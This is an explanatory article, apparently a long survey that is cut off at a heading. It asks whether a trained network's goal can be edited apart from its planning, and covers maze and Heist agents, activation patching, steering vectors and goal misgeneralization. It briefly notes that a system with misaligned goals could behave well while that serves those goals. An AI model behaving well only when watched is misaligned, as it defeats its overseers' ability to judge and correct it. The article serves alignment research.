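# Is Goal Selection Separable from Planning in Trained Neural Networks?

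## What it means for a goal to be separate from planning

A neural network that has learned to act, such as by moving a character through a maze or picking the next word of a poem, often behaves as though it were pursuing a target. A target is a particular thing or state, such as a maze square, a key or a rhyme word. Researchers call such a network a policy, meaning a function that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. Its behaviour seems to involve two computations. Target selection determines which target the agent pursues, and the planning machinery works out how to reach it, either by explicit search through possible moves or by learned shortcuts that make search unnecessary.

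Ordinary software separates the goal from the planning by design. A satellite navigation program takes the destination as an input and uses the same route-finding code for every address. Nobody designs the inside of a trained network this way. Training adjusts its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to inputs, until its behaviour scores well, and many internal arrangements can score equally well. It is therefore an open question for each network whether someone could change its goal without impairing its ability to plan.

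The question matters because a capable system may pursue something its makers did not intend. The post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes aligning an AI by finding its internal search process and pointing it at a target people have chosen. Retargeting means changing a trained network's target by editing its weights or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Most of the evidence on whether retargeting works comes from networks that play board games or simple video games. These networks are far weaker than the models in use in late 2026.

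### Three things "goal" can mean

Suppose a network steers a mouse to cheese in a maze. The network's "goal" might be the kind of object it pursues, such as cheese rather than keys. It might be the cheese's location, as the network represents it. Or it might be how the network values outcomes, including whether it ranks a large piece far away above a crumb nearby and how long a detour it will take to reach either.

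Changing where the mouse takes the cheese to be and changing what it seeks require different edits. If an experimenter makes the network represent cheese in an empty corner, the mouse will go to that corner, but it is still seeking cheese and is wrong about where the cheese is. Making it seek keys instead means changing what it does whenever a key is in view, wherever the key is. Success with the first edit is no evidence that anyone could make the second.

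A goal can be described more or less specifically. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and whether it would run after a new piece that replaced the old one. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the answer depends on how the observer chose to describe goals and agents. That may be right about having a goal in general, but separability is narrower. Testing it requires two targets that an experimenter has described in advance, an edit, and a check on which target the agent then reaches. The objection still has some force, because a network might easily exchange one maze square for another but have no equivalent way to exchange cheese for keys, so a claim of separability has to name the targets it covers.

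### Three agents in a corridor

An agent in a corridor of five cells can illustrate what it means for a goal to be separate from planning. The cells are numbered from left to right, and the agent moves one cell left or right at each step. Entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent earns more by arriving sooner.

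Agent A stores an instruction for each cell, and the instruction is always "go right". Agent B stores a movement rule (step toward the target, stop on reaching it) and a slot that holds "target = 5". Agent C stores a number for each move, called its action value, and picks the move with the higher number. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) gives the standard definition of action value, which is the move's immediate reward plus the discount times the value of the cell it leads to. Moving right from cell 4 earns a reward of 1 immediately, so its value is 1. Moving right from cell 3 earns no immediate reward but leads to a cell worth 1, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.81 for moving right from cell 2 and 0.729 from cell 1. Moving left always has a lower value because the agent would have to retrace its steps. From cell 4, for example, moving left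 has a value of 0.81.

Now someone wants each agent to go to cell 1 and stop there.

| Agent | What it stores to reach cell 5 | What it must store to reach cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Go right" in cells 1 to 4 | "Go left" in cells 2 to 5 |
| B | The movement rule; target = 5 | The same rule; target = 1 |
| C | Right from cells 1 to 4: 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1. Left from the same cells: 0.656, 0.656, 0.729, 0.81 | Left from cells 2 to 5: 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729. Right from the same cells: 0.81, 0.729, 0.656, 0.656 |

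Agent B needs one edit. Agent A needs a new instruction in every cell it might start from, so the editor has to do the planning by working out which way to go from each cell. This is trivial in a corridor, but in a maze the editor would have to solve the maze by hand. Agent C needs a whole new set of numbers, because each number in its table depends on both where the reward is and how far away it is, and no part of the table stores either one separately.

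If agent C is changed to pick the lower number instead of the higher, it will walk left from cells 2, 3 and 4 and end up against the wall in cell 1. An experimenter who tested only cell 1 as a new goal might conclude that this small edit had retargeted the agent. But the edit works because cell 1 is at the opposite end from cell 5. It could never send agent C to cell 3, whereas agent B goes there as readily as to any other cell.

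Agent C also shows that it is possible to identify an agent's target without finding a place to change it. The numbers in its table rise toward cell 5, so anyone who inspects them can tell where the reward is, but no entry sets the target the way agent B's slot does.

A trained network may not match any of these exactly. It might combine something like agent B's slot with agent A's fixed habits for situations that were common in training. Resetting the slot would then redirect the agent in some situations and have no effect in others.

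### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter

All three agents step right in every cell from 1 to 4, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching them there. New surroundings might help a little. If someone adds a sixth cell beyond the reward and starts the agents there, agent B steps left and agent A has no instruction to follow. But a longer list of instructions would have covered cell 6 too, and for any finite set of tests, some list would pass them all.

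Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying how a machine could infer what people want from what they do, but their mathematics applies to any policy. In their setup, a reward function *R* assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every state. A planner *p* is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with an observed policy π if *p* returns exactly π when given *R*, written *p*(*R*) = π.

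"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The observed policy alone therefore rules out no reward function.

For an agent that walks right along the corridor, all of the following pairs fit perfectly:

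- a planner that maximises discounted reward, with a reward for reaching cell 5;
- a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs "go right", with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that looks only one move ahead, with a reward of 1 for each step to the right;
- a planner that makes discounted reward as low as it can, with a penalty for reaching cell 5.

The last of these is a perfect minimiser of the negated reward. The two minus signs cancel, so the agent walks right, as the maximiser does.

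Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes it down, and found that simplicity does not pick out the sensible pair. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so a sensible pair and its double negation are about equally simple. The planner that ignores rewards is close to the shortest possible, since it needs little beyond the policy itself. They also conjectured that a sensible account of a human being would be much longer than these degenerate ones, because it would have to record all of the person's biases. This conjecture matters less for a corridor walker, whose sensible description is short, but the double negation applies to every agent, however simple.

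According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people get around this difficulty in daily life by relying on shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to err. Such assumptions help only partly because, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, several reward functions typically fit the same policy even when the observer has settled on a model of how the agent chooses. An agent that keeps failing to reach a target may also have the goal but lack the skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this as one reason for studying a model's internal representations together with its behaviour. Its other reason is that a system with misaligned goals could behave well whenever good behaviour served those goals.

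The theorem assumes that the observer sees only the policy. Examining the network's internals helps a great deal, because agents A, B and C behave identically but differ considerably inside. It does not guarantee a single answer, though. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Many subsets of the network reproduced its behaviour without error. Two different algorithms passed a strict causal test, in which the experimenter changes an internal value and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts, and each matched the network in several places.

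Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic response of accepting an explanation if it lets people predict and manipulate the network. That standard is reasonable for retargeting. "Maximises a reward" and "minimises its negative" may describe the same mechanism, and an edit that redirects that mechanism works under either description. Retargeting therefore depends on whether such an edit exists and how well it works.

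### Five properties of a separable goal

"Separable" is too coarse a word for judging experiments, because an edit can succeed in one respect and fail in another. These respects can be divided into five properties.

- A goal representation is readable if someone can decode the target from the network's internal state.
- It is swappable if editing it changes which target the agent pursues.
- It is competence-preserving if the agent still navigates well after the edit.
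- It is general if it accepts targets that the agent never pursued in training.
- It is complete if nothing else in the network still pursues the old target.

Agent B's slot has all five properties. Agent C's table is readable but has no representation that an experimenter could swap. An agent that turned toward its new target but then walked into walls would have a swappable goal but damaged planning. A slot that worked only for values seen in training would lack generality. The mixture of slot and habits lacks completeness. A demonstration can miss this failure most easily, because the agent may do as the experimenter intends in every situation tested but return to its old target in an untested one.

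Completeness is also the property that matters most for safety. A game-playing network that goes to the new target nine times in ten makes a good demonstration, but that success rate would not be reassuring in a powerful system whose original target was harmful.

### Where a target might sit in a network

Two kinds of network supply most of the cases, and they hold information in different forms.

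A convolutional network processes images and game boards. Each layer slides small pattern detectors across its input, and each detector produces a channel, which is a grid of activations showing how strongly the detector's pattern appears at each location. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a maze-solving network that has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations at that point. The grid corresponds to the layout of the maze, so a channel that responds to cheese has high activations where the cheese is.

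In this arrangement, "goal" can mean the location the agent heads for or the kind of thing it seeks. The cheese's location appears in the activations as a peak at one place in the grid, and an experimenter can draw a peak somewhere else. The weights make the channel respond to cheese and make later layers steer toward whatever the channel marks. Editing activations may therefore change the goal's location without changing what the agent seeks. An experimenter can also edit the weights, and in one survival game, redirecting the agent required grafted weights.

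A transformer, the design behind current language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the sequence it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, write the update for layer ℓ in a form that comes to

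*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (a small network applied to each position separately) transforms the information already at each position. The vector at any layer is the token's original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added.

If the model represents a planned rhyme word, the representation is more likely to be a direction in the residual stream, which has many dimensions and no map on which to look for a peak. The experimenter has to find that direction, the position in the text where it occurs, and the range of layers that carry it. Because the layers add their contributions together, several of them can write the same information, so editing one contribution may leave other copies untouched.

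### What each tool can establish

A probe tests for readability. The experimenter runs the network on many inputs, records the activations, labels each record with the true target, and trains a small classifier to predict the label. If the classifier predicts well on records it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the target. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random labels, since a powerful classifier may compute the target even when the network has not. This is a real danger with mazes because the cheese is visible in the input image. A good enough probe could find it in the early layers of almost any network, including one that does not pursue cheese.

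A probe gives no evidence on the other four properties, because it shows only that information is present, and the network may never use that information. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may represent the target in a form the probe cannot detect.

Researchers get evidence that a network uses some information by interfering with the network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes activation patching as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that activation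 was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else or, as Barez and colleagues' remarks on redundancy suggest, there was a second copy.

To test whether a goal is separate from planning, the experimenter saves activations from a run in which the agent had another target and inserts them into the current run. If the agent then heads for that other target, the goal representation can be swapped, and if it gets there by a sensible route, it can still plan. Reaching the target is stronger evidence than a single changed step. The test can't be fully general, because the experimenter can insert only activations that the network produces on some actual input.

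A patch can also carry over more than the target. Two mazes with cheese in different places usually have different walls too, and the agent might be reacting to those. A control patch from a maze with different walls but cheese in the same place can test for this, since it should change nothing. The choice of metric and patching method also matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different choices could lead to different conclusions about the same model, and it found tentative signs that some methods push a model into states it would not normally enter.

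Steering changes activations without copying them from a saved run. The experimenter adds a fixed vector *v* to the activations *h*, giving *h* + α*v*, where α controls the strength, or replaces a particular activation with a chosen number. A common choice of *v* is the average activation over inputs that show some feature minus the average over inputs that lack it. Like patching, steering can show that a goal is swappable and competence-preserving. It tests generality better, because the experimenter can set a target that the agent has never pursued.

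An attempt may fail only because the vector was applied at the wrong strength. A successful attempt shows that the vector influences behaviour, but Barez and colleagues warn that it may alter several features at once or work through a pathway the network does not normally use. For example, an agent that is simply being pushed left in a maze looks, for a while, like an agent whose new target is on the left. Trying several targets and starting points is the obvious way to distinguish these cases.

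In an ablation, the experimenter removes part of the network's activity and watches what the agent does. This can mean setting activations to zero or to their average value, or subtracting the one direction that a probe uses to read the target. If the agent stops heading for its target, the removed part was necessary in some way, but damage to the planner would produce the same result, so the experimenter has to check that the agent can still move competently toward other things. If the agent heads for the target as before, the removed part was not the only thing directing it there. Ablation can therefore reveal that other parts are involved, but it cannot rule them out, because a backup mechanism may stay idle in every situation the experimenter tries. Barez and colleagues report that the set of components researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour typically explains only 60 to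 80 per cent of the variation in it.

Experimenters can also check completeness when the target is visible in the input. They first edit the network so that it registers cheese at some square. They then restore the network, move the real cheese to that square, and compare how reliably the agent gets there in each case. Moving the real cheese gives every mechanism in the network the same new information, so if it works better than the edit, the edit has probably missed something.

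## A maze agent whose target can be moved by editing activations

Research on retargeting trained policies largely begins with a simulated mouse in a maze. In March 2023, Mini and colleagues posted an account of redirecting the mouse by changing a single number inside its network, and in October they published a paper with further measurements. To their knowledge, they were the first to pinpoint a goal representation inside a trained policy network. The network has 3.5 million parameters, which is tiny compared with the models of late 2026 but still large enough to be hard for people to understand.

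The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a randomly generated maze that contains one piece of cheese. At every step the network takes in a 64 × 64 pixel image of the whole maze, passes it through 15 convolutional layers, and outputs a probability for each of five actions (the four directions and staying put). It has no memory, so each move depends only on the current image. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares.

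### Why the mouse sometimes ignores the cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study of agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They trained 15 versions, and for version *n* they placed the cheese only in the top-right *n* × *n* squares of the maze. Mini and colleagues chose the version with a 5 × 5 region. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. After 200 million steps across 100,000 mazes, the mouse found the cheese in nearly every training episode.

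When the cheese can be anywhere, the same mouse sometimes walks to it and sometimes passes it and heads for the top-right corner, but it rarely gets lost. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its reward specified. Their other main example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent dodged obstacles as well as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

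To distinguish this failure from incompetence, they tested whether an agent's path through a small grid was better explained by the agent pursuing some square as a goal or by it following a fixed program with no goal. They scored each explanation by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the path, so a lower score means a better fit. For an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, the goal explanation scored 14.1 and the fixed program scored 30. For an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the scores were 72 and 69, so the fixed program fitted slightly better.

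In such cases the skill carried over to new mazes and the goal did not, but this behaviour alone doesn't show that the two sit in different parts of the network. A mouse with a strong habit of going up and right wherever the walls allow would also reach the corner competently, without storing the corner as a target anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple account of how training can produce an agent with the wrong goal. Suppose total reward always lies between 0 and 1, and "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" call for different behaviour in only a fraction α of the training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner then scores within α of the best possible average. If training can stop at any policy within ε of that best average, it can accept the corner-seeker when α is no larger than ε.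 The paper proposes having an adversary keep choosing mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In theory this rules out the corner-seeker, but in the paper's experiments it made the failure less common and did not always remove it.

This reasoning fits the 5 × 5 mouse less well than it fits a mouse that always found cheese in the corner square itself, as one author pointed out in the discussion under Mini and colleagues' post. Going to the corner does not earn the reward when the cheese is three squares away, so the network must have learned something about cheese too. It seems to have learned both targets. Dorn et al. (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, likewise found agents that pursued a mixture of goals, and they suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues.

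More varied training helps, but how much variety an agent needs differs between games. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. In the mazes, agents still tended to head for the corner until the region where cheese could appear in training was quite large.

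### Predicting which target it takes

If the mouse has two targets, something must determine which one it pursues in a given maze. Mini and colleagues looked for regularities in its behaviour before they examined the network's internals. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept those with a decision square, a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. They also dropped mazes with cheese in the old 5 × 5 region, which left 5,239 mazes.

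In these mazes the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time, so anyone who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted sum of features, did better using only three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
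- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The fitted model was 82.4 per cent accurate on held-out mazes, making a little over a third fewer errors than the baseline. An increase in any of the three distances lowered the predicted chance that the agent would reach the cheese. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, and without it accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent.

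Cheese attracted the mouse more when its straight-line distance from the fork was shorter, even after the regression controlled for the number of steps. This is odd because the mouse has to walk around walls, so an agent that simply discounted delayed rewards, like those in the corridor example, would consider only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit of it.

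The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance is weaker than for the other two effects. Straight-line distance and step distance are strongly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate, and dropping straight-line distance lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. In a second batch of mazes, including it did not improve some of the regressions. The evidence for step distance is stronger because the researchers also lengthened the route by hand while holding the straight-line distances fixed, and the mouse then became far less likely to go for the cheese.

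### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues inspected the 128 channels about halfway through the network and found 11 that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, activations are positive where the cheese is and mostly negative elsewhere, and moving the cheese left moves the positive patch left too. This signal may take several layers to form. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, inspected earlier layers of a network from the same family and saw channels for walls, paths and the mouse, but none that responded only to the cheese.

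A channel can track the cheese without affecting the mouse's moves. To test for an effect, Mini and colleagues replaced the values of the 11 channels with values from a run on a second maze, a form of activation patching called resampling. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the second maze had cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place but the walls differed.

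The comparison is more informative than either number alone. We shouldn't expect 100 per cent in the first condition, because cheese in a new place may be down the same branch of the fork and this mouse often ignores cheese. The 11 per cent shows that the channels carry something besides the cheese's location, since nothing would have changed if they carried only that.

The effect looks much smaller when averaged over every square in the maze. Action probabilities changed by 1.26 per cent when the cheese location was random and 0.88 per cent when it was the same. For 11 other randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent, so the cheese's location made no real difference there. The researchers conceded in their post that these results were somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only location. They also noted that many trivial changes could produce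 the same average as a few large ones at important squares.

Resampling can insert only patterns that some real maze produces. In the next experiment, which did not have this limit, the researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5 at every step, a value they had chosen by hand on a single maze. In many mazes, the mouse then walked to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation, ignoring the real cheese on the way. In others, it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

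To measure success, Mini and colleagues calculated how likely the mouse was to walk directly to the chosen square. A long walk multiplies many probabilities together, so a raw figure would penalise distant squares. They therefore took the geometric mean,

*P* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step *i* and *t* is the number of steps. In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese taken out, *P* averaged 0.647 over all squares for the edit to channel 55. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, raised it to 0.695.

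*P* is an average per step and does not measure how often the mouse reaches its destination. A mouse that made the correct move with probability 0.647 at each of ten steps would complete the direct walk only about 1.3 per cent of the time, and one with probability 0.695 about 2.6 per cent. Either mouse would arrive more often than that, because it can take a wrong step and come back.

The mouse's chance of reaching a square fell sharply with the square's distance from the usual path between the starting corner and the top right, but the edit improved that chance at every distance. In a comment under the post, a co-author made an off-the-cuff guess that the success rate in the largest mazes was roughly 50 per cent for the top-left corner and 14 per cent for the bottom-right.

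As a completeness check, Mini and colleagues also moved the real cheese to each square and recomputed *P*. This worked better than any of their edits, which suggested to them that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. Part of the gap might have a simpler explanation, since changing one value in a grid to a large number poorly imitates the pattern that real cheese produces. But editing more channels worked better than editing channel 55 alone, even when the single edit was stronger, which favours the view that the information is spread across channels.

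### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The researchers had found another way to influence the mouse before they knew about channel 55. They ran the network twice on the same maze *m* with the mouse on its starting square, once with cheese at location *x* and once without any, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

*v*(*m*, *x*) = Activ(*m*, cheese at *x*, mouse at start) − Activ(*m*, no cheese, mouse at start).

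This is the cheese vector, and it covers every activation at the layer. They then steered the mouse at each later step by subtracting the vector (strength α = −1) or adding it (α = +1).

If a layer had only two activations, with values (1, 3) when cheese was present and (0, 2) when it was absent, the cheese vector would be the difference, (1, 1). On the starting square, subtracting this vector restores the no-cheese activations exactly, by construction. Once the mouse has moved, the image and the activations are different, so subtracting the same vector is not guaranteed to have a sensible effect.

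Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector sharply reduced the probability that the mouse headed for the cheese at the decision square, and it mostly went toward the top right instead. Replacing the vector with random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, so disruption alone does not explain the effect. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more likely to head for the cheese.

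Turner, who supervised the project, then built a vector for the other target, the top-right corner. In many mazes the highest square the mouse can reach on the right is some way below that corner of the grid. Turner opened a corridor to the corner, recorded the activations with the mouse at the start, and subtracted the activations for the original maze. Adding this difference to the activations drew the mouse more strongly to the top right. In some mazes it now reached the corner, whereas the unedited mouse had settled in a dead end nearby. Subtracting the vector did nothing, the reverse of the pattern for the cheese vector.

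Turner had no explanation for either asymmetry. His coauthor Peli Grietzer had proposed that the cheese vector changes whether the network detects cheese at a given location. Subtracting the vector would then erase the cheese, while adding it would signal cheese that the network had already detected. Similar reasoning might apply to the top-right vector. Adding it would signal an open path to the corner, and subtracting it in a maze without such a path would remove nothing.

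The two edits also work together. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, with little sign that the edits interfered with each other. Turner found that the cheese vector also worked on nearly all of the related networks. It had no effect on the one trained with cheese always in the corner square, because that mouse never goes out of its way for cheese.

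At 20 times its normal strength, however, the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to go down or left. A top-right vector taken from a small maze could also fail in a larger one, where the mouse navigated competently but to the middle. This suggests the vector may represent a location on the grid more than a general preference for corners.

### Belief or motivation

The original post described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivations". A commenter asked Mini and colleagues why they did not describe it as the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. The commenter argued that moving the cheese should obviously change the agent's beliefs about the world and leave its desire for cheese the same.

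Two of the authors replied. Grietzer answered that different channels encoding the cheese's location seem to start different computations, each of which encourages the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions, so the channels are not interchangeable copies of one belief. For instance, editing channel 42 had a much more local effect than editing channel 55 or 88 in the same way. On this view, each channel works as a gate that lets the sight of cheese trigger a particular bit of cheese-seeking.

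The other author questioned the distinction, arguing that any motivation must ultimately be made of parts that are not motivations, just as a machine is made of parts that do not do the machine's job. If "cheese-seeking motivation" means the computations that draw the mouse toward a spot that normally contains cheese, then changing the cheese's represented location is one way to change that motivation.

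The commenter accepted that motivation reduces to simpler parts and that editing beliefs can redirect behaviour, but doubted that this would give "scalable control". If a mouse only walks to cheese, it is obvious which false belief will send it to a given square. To make a capable agent put the red balls in the blue basket, someone would have to find a false picture of the world that led the agent, through all its complicated plans, to do exactly that. The commenter thought other parts of an agent might allow such control and would reserve the word "values" for those parts. The author agreed, and said that internal retargeting did not seem very practical for advanced AI and had not been the main appeal of the work.

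The experiments mostly favour the commenter's reading. In many mazes, subtracting the cheese vector produced nearly the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the image. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. The effect should depend on position like this if subtracting the vector creates a blind spot, but not if it weakens the network's attraction to cheese. Adding the vector had little effect, which also fits the blind-spot explanation if the network already registers the cheese.

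Another commenter made the point with the extreme case of editing the input pixels. Subtracting the cheese there would just delete it from the picture, and the same subtraction should keep working in later layers as long as the network is still decoding the image. Its success halfway through might therefore show only that the network is still decoding the image at that layer.

Hiding the cheese does not fully explain the vector's effect, because Mini and colleagues found a few mazes in which subtracting the vector and removing the cheese led to different behaviour. Grietzer's point about the channels also stands, though purely perceptual detectors could feed different later computations in the same way. The top-right vector is perhaps the best candidate for an edit to motivation. The researchers suggested that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner and that the vector raises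 it. But they obtained the vector by changing something visible in the maze, so it too could work by making the network detect a corridor that isn't there.

None of these edits made the mouse seek a new kind of thing. Depending on the edit, it went to a false cheese location, stopped responding to the cheese, or went more readily to a corner it already favoured.

### Where the target merges with the route

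The cheese-tracking channels are in the middle of the network, and the later layers convert their activations into a move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a post from July 2023, examined the last convolutional layer of the same network and found several channels with simple meanings, such as "go up" or "go right", that do not distinguish between the two targets.

Channel 73, the "go right" channel, illustrates this. The post selected forks where the channel was strongly active. When the cheese was in its training region, it lay to the right at 98 per cent of these forks. When the cheese was elsewhere, it lay to the right at only 33 per cent and the corner lay to the right at 67 per cent, but the mouse still went right 98 per cent of the time. By this stage the network appears to have combined where to go with how to get there, so a single number pushes the mouse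 in one direction whichever target lies that way. This looks more like corridor agent C's action values than agent B's slot.

The post then tested whether such a channel causes the mouse's moves. It used 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is usually a mistake, and set the "go up" channel to zero throughout. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent before. This is not general retargeting, because removing a "go up" signal helps when the cheese is at the bottom but would presumably hurt when it is at the top. The edit resembles the sign flip, which could send agent C only to the opposite end of the corridor.

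Changing the target without disrupting navigation therefore requires editing the network at an earlier point, where the cheese's location is still distinct from the route. There, the location is visible in the activations and can be changed within limits. The mouse's navigation remains largely intact after the edit, and it follows corridors to its new destination. The representation also generalizes fairly well to new locations. Training put cheese only in the 5 × 5 region, but edits could draw the mouse to squares well outside it, though less successfully the farther those squares were from its usual route. These experiments did not test whether the network could accept a target other than cheese or the corner.

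The study is weakest on completeness. Real cheese steers the mouse more effectively than the edits do, so some of the mechanisms that respond to cheese remain unidentified. The mouse also remains drawn to the top right corner, whatever location an experimenter writes in. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse still usually went to the top right.

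That failure also shows that the 11 channels have little to do with target selection itself. They supply the location of one candidate, and something later in the network determines whether the mouse pursues that candidate or the corner. Three distances predict the outcome fairly well, but nobody in this study found the computation that produces it. A mouse with one kind of cheese and one favourite corner offers few chances to look for that computation, which is a reason to study an agent that must choose among several targets, as a follow-up did.

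## An agent that must choose among several targets

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, extends the maze research to the game Heist. Heist and the mouse's maze both belong to Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A Heist level contains a gem and up to three keys (blue, green and red), each of which opens a lock of the same colour. The agent must open the locks in a fixed order, and the game awards points only for stealing the gem (*EnvGen*, 2024).

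The keys in Heist are a means of reaching the gem, whereas the mouse was rewarded directly for reaching the cheese. An agent that fetches the blue key first is already carrying out part of a plan to reach the gem, so target selection in Heist overlaps with planning. Making the agent prefer the green key changes its next step but not necessarily its final goal.

The researchers used a network with five convolutional layers, compared with the mouse's 15, to have less to analyse. They took the design from *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of an agent that plays CoinRun. This smaller network could not learn Heist from the usual fixed set of 200 to 500 levels, so they gave it an unlimited supply. They trained it for about 800 million steps, four times Procgen's default. By then it had mastered the game, with an average reward of 9.99.

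To see which target the agent would choose freely, the researchers built a cross-shaped maze with no locks. Each of the four arms held one object (a key or the gem), and the arrangement varied between trials. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but about 93 per cent of the time it went for the blue key first. The researchers had hoped to study how it weighed targets against each other, but they found a strong bias toward the order that training had required, which was blue, green, red and then the gem. Like the mouse's trips to the corner, this habit was useful in training and persists where it no longer is. It also leaves less selection to explain, since a network with a fixed order mainly needs to register how far through the order it is.

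### Shared channels

The mouse's network had channels that tracked cheese, so the Heist network might have had separate channels for each key. The researchers tested this in a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. They recorded one walk through the maze, and at each step they showed the network four versions of the scene that differed only in the object. They averaged each channel's activations over the grid.

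The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. During the walk, a channel's average activation rose and fell in nearly the same way for every object. The correlation between objects averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last two convolutional layers. The researchers concluded that the network encodes the target by how active a channel is and does not reserve channels for particular targets.

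The correlations alone are weak evidence for this. Two series that differ only by a constant, such as 1, 2, 3 and 5, 6, 7, correlate perfectly, but so would the activations of a channel that tracked only the agent's position, because the agent made the same moves each time. The evidence that these channels distinguish the objects comes from the gaps between the curves. Even those gaps might partly reflect colour, since replacing a blue key with a green one changes the image. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced a maze agent's preference between objects to which of the image's red, green and blue components it had learned to use to detect its goal.

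Dedicated units might still have been mixed together within the channels. To check, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. They trained five on each of the two layers, each with four times as many units as the layer had channels. The agent played about as well when they replaced the original activations with the autoencoders' output, so little of importance had been lost. No unit specialised in a single target. The method can find meaningful units in other game-playing agents. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an agent that has to discover a hidden sorting rule, and one unit in its autoencoder was active when the agent tried putting circles in a particular bucket at the start of an episode. The negative result in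 Heist is therefore some evidence against dedicated units, though another method might still find a separation that this one missed.

Only part of the network shares channels in this way. In the first layer, conv1a, the researchers found five channels that each detected blue keys with more than 90 per cent accuracy, five that did so for red keys and three for the gem. The network seems to start with specialised detectors and soon combine their signals.

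### Adding one constant to a whole layer

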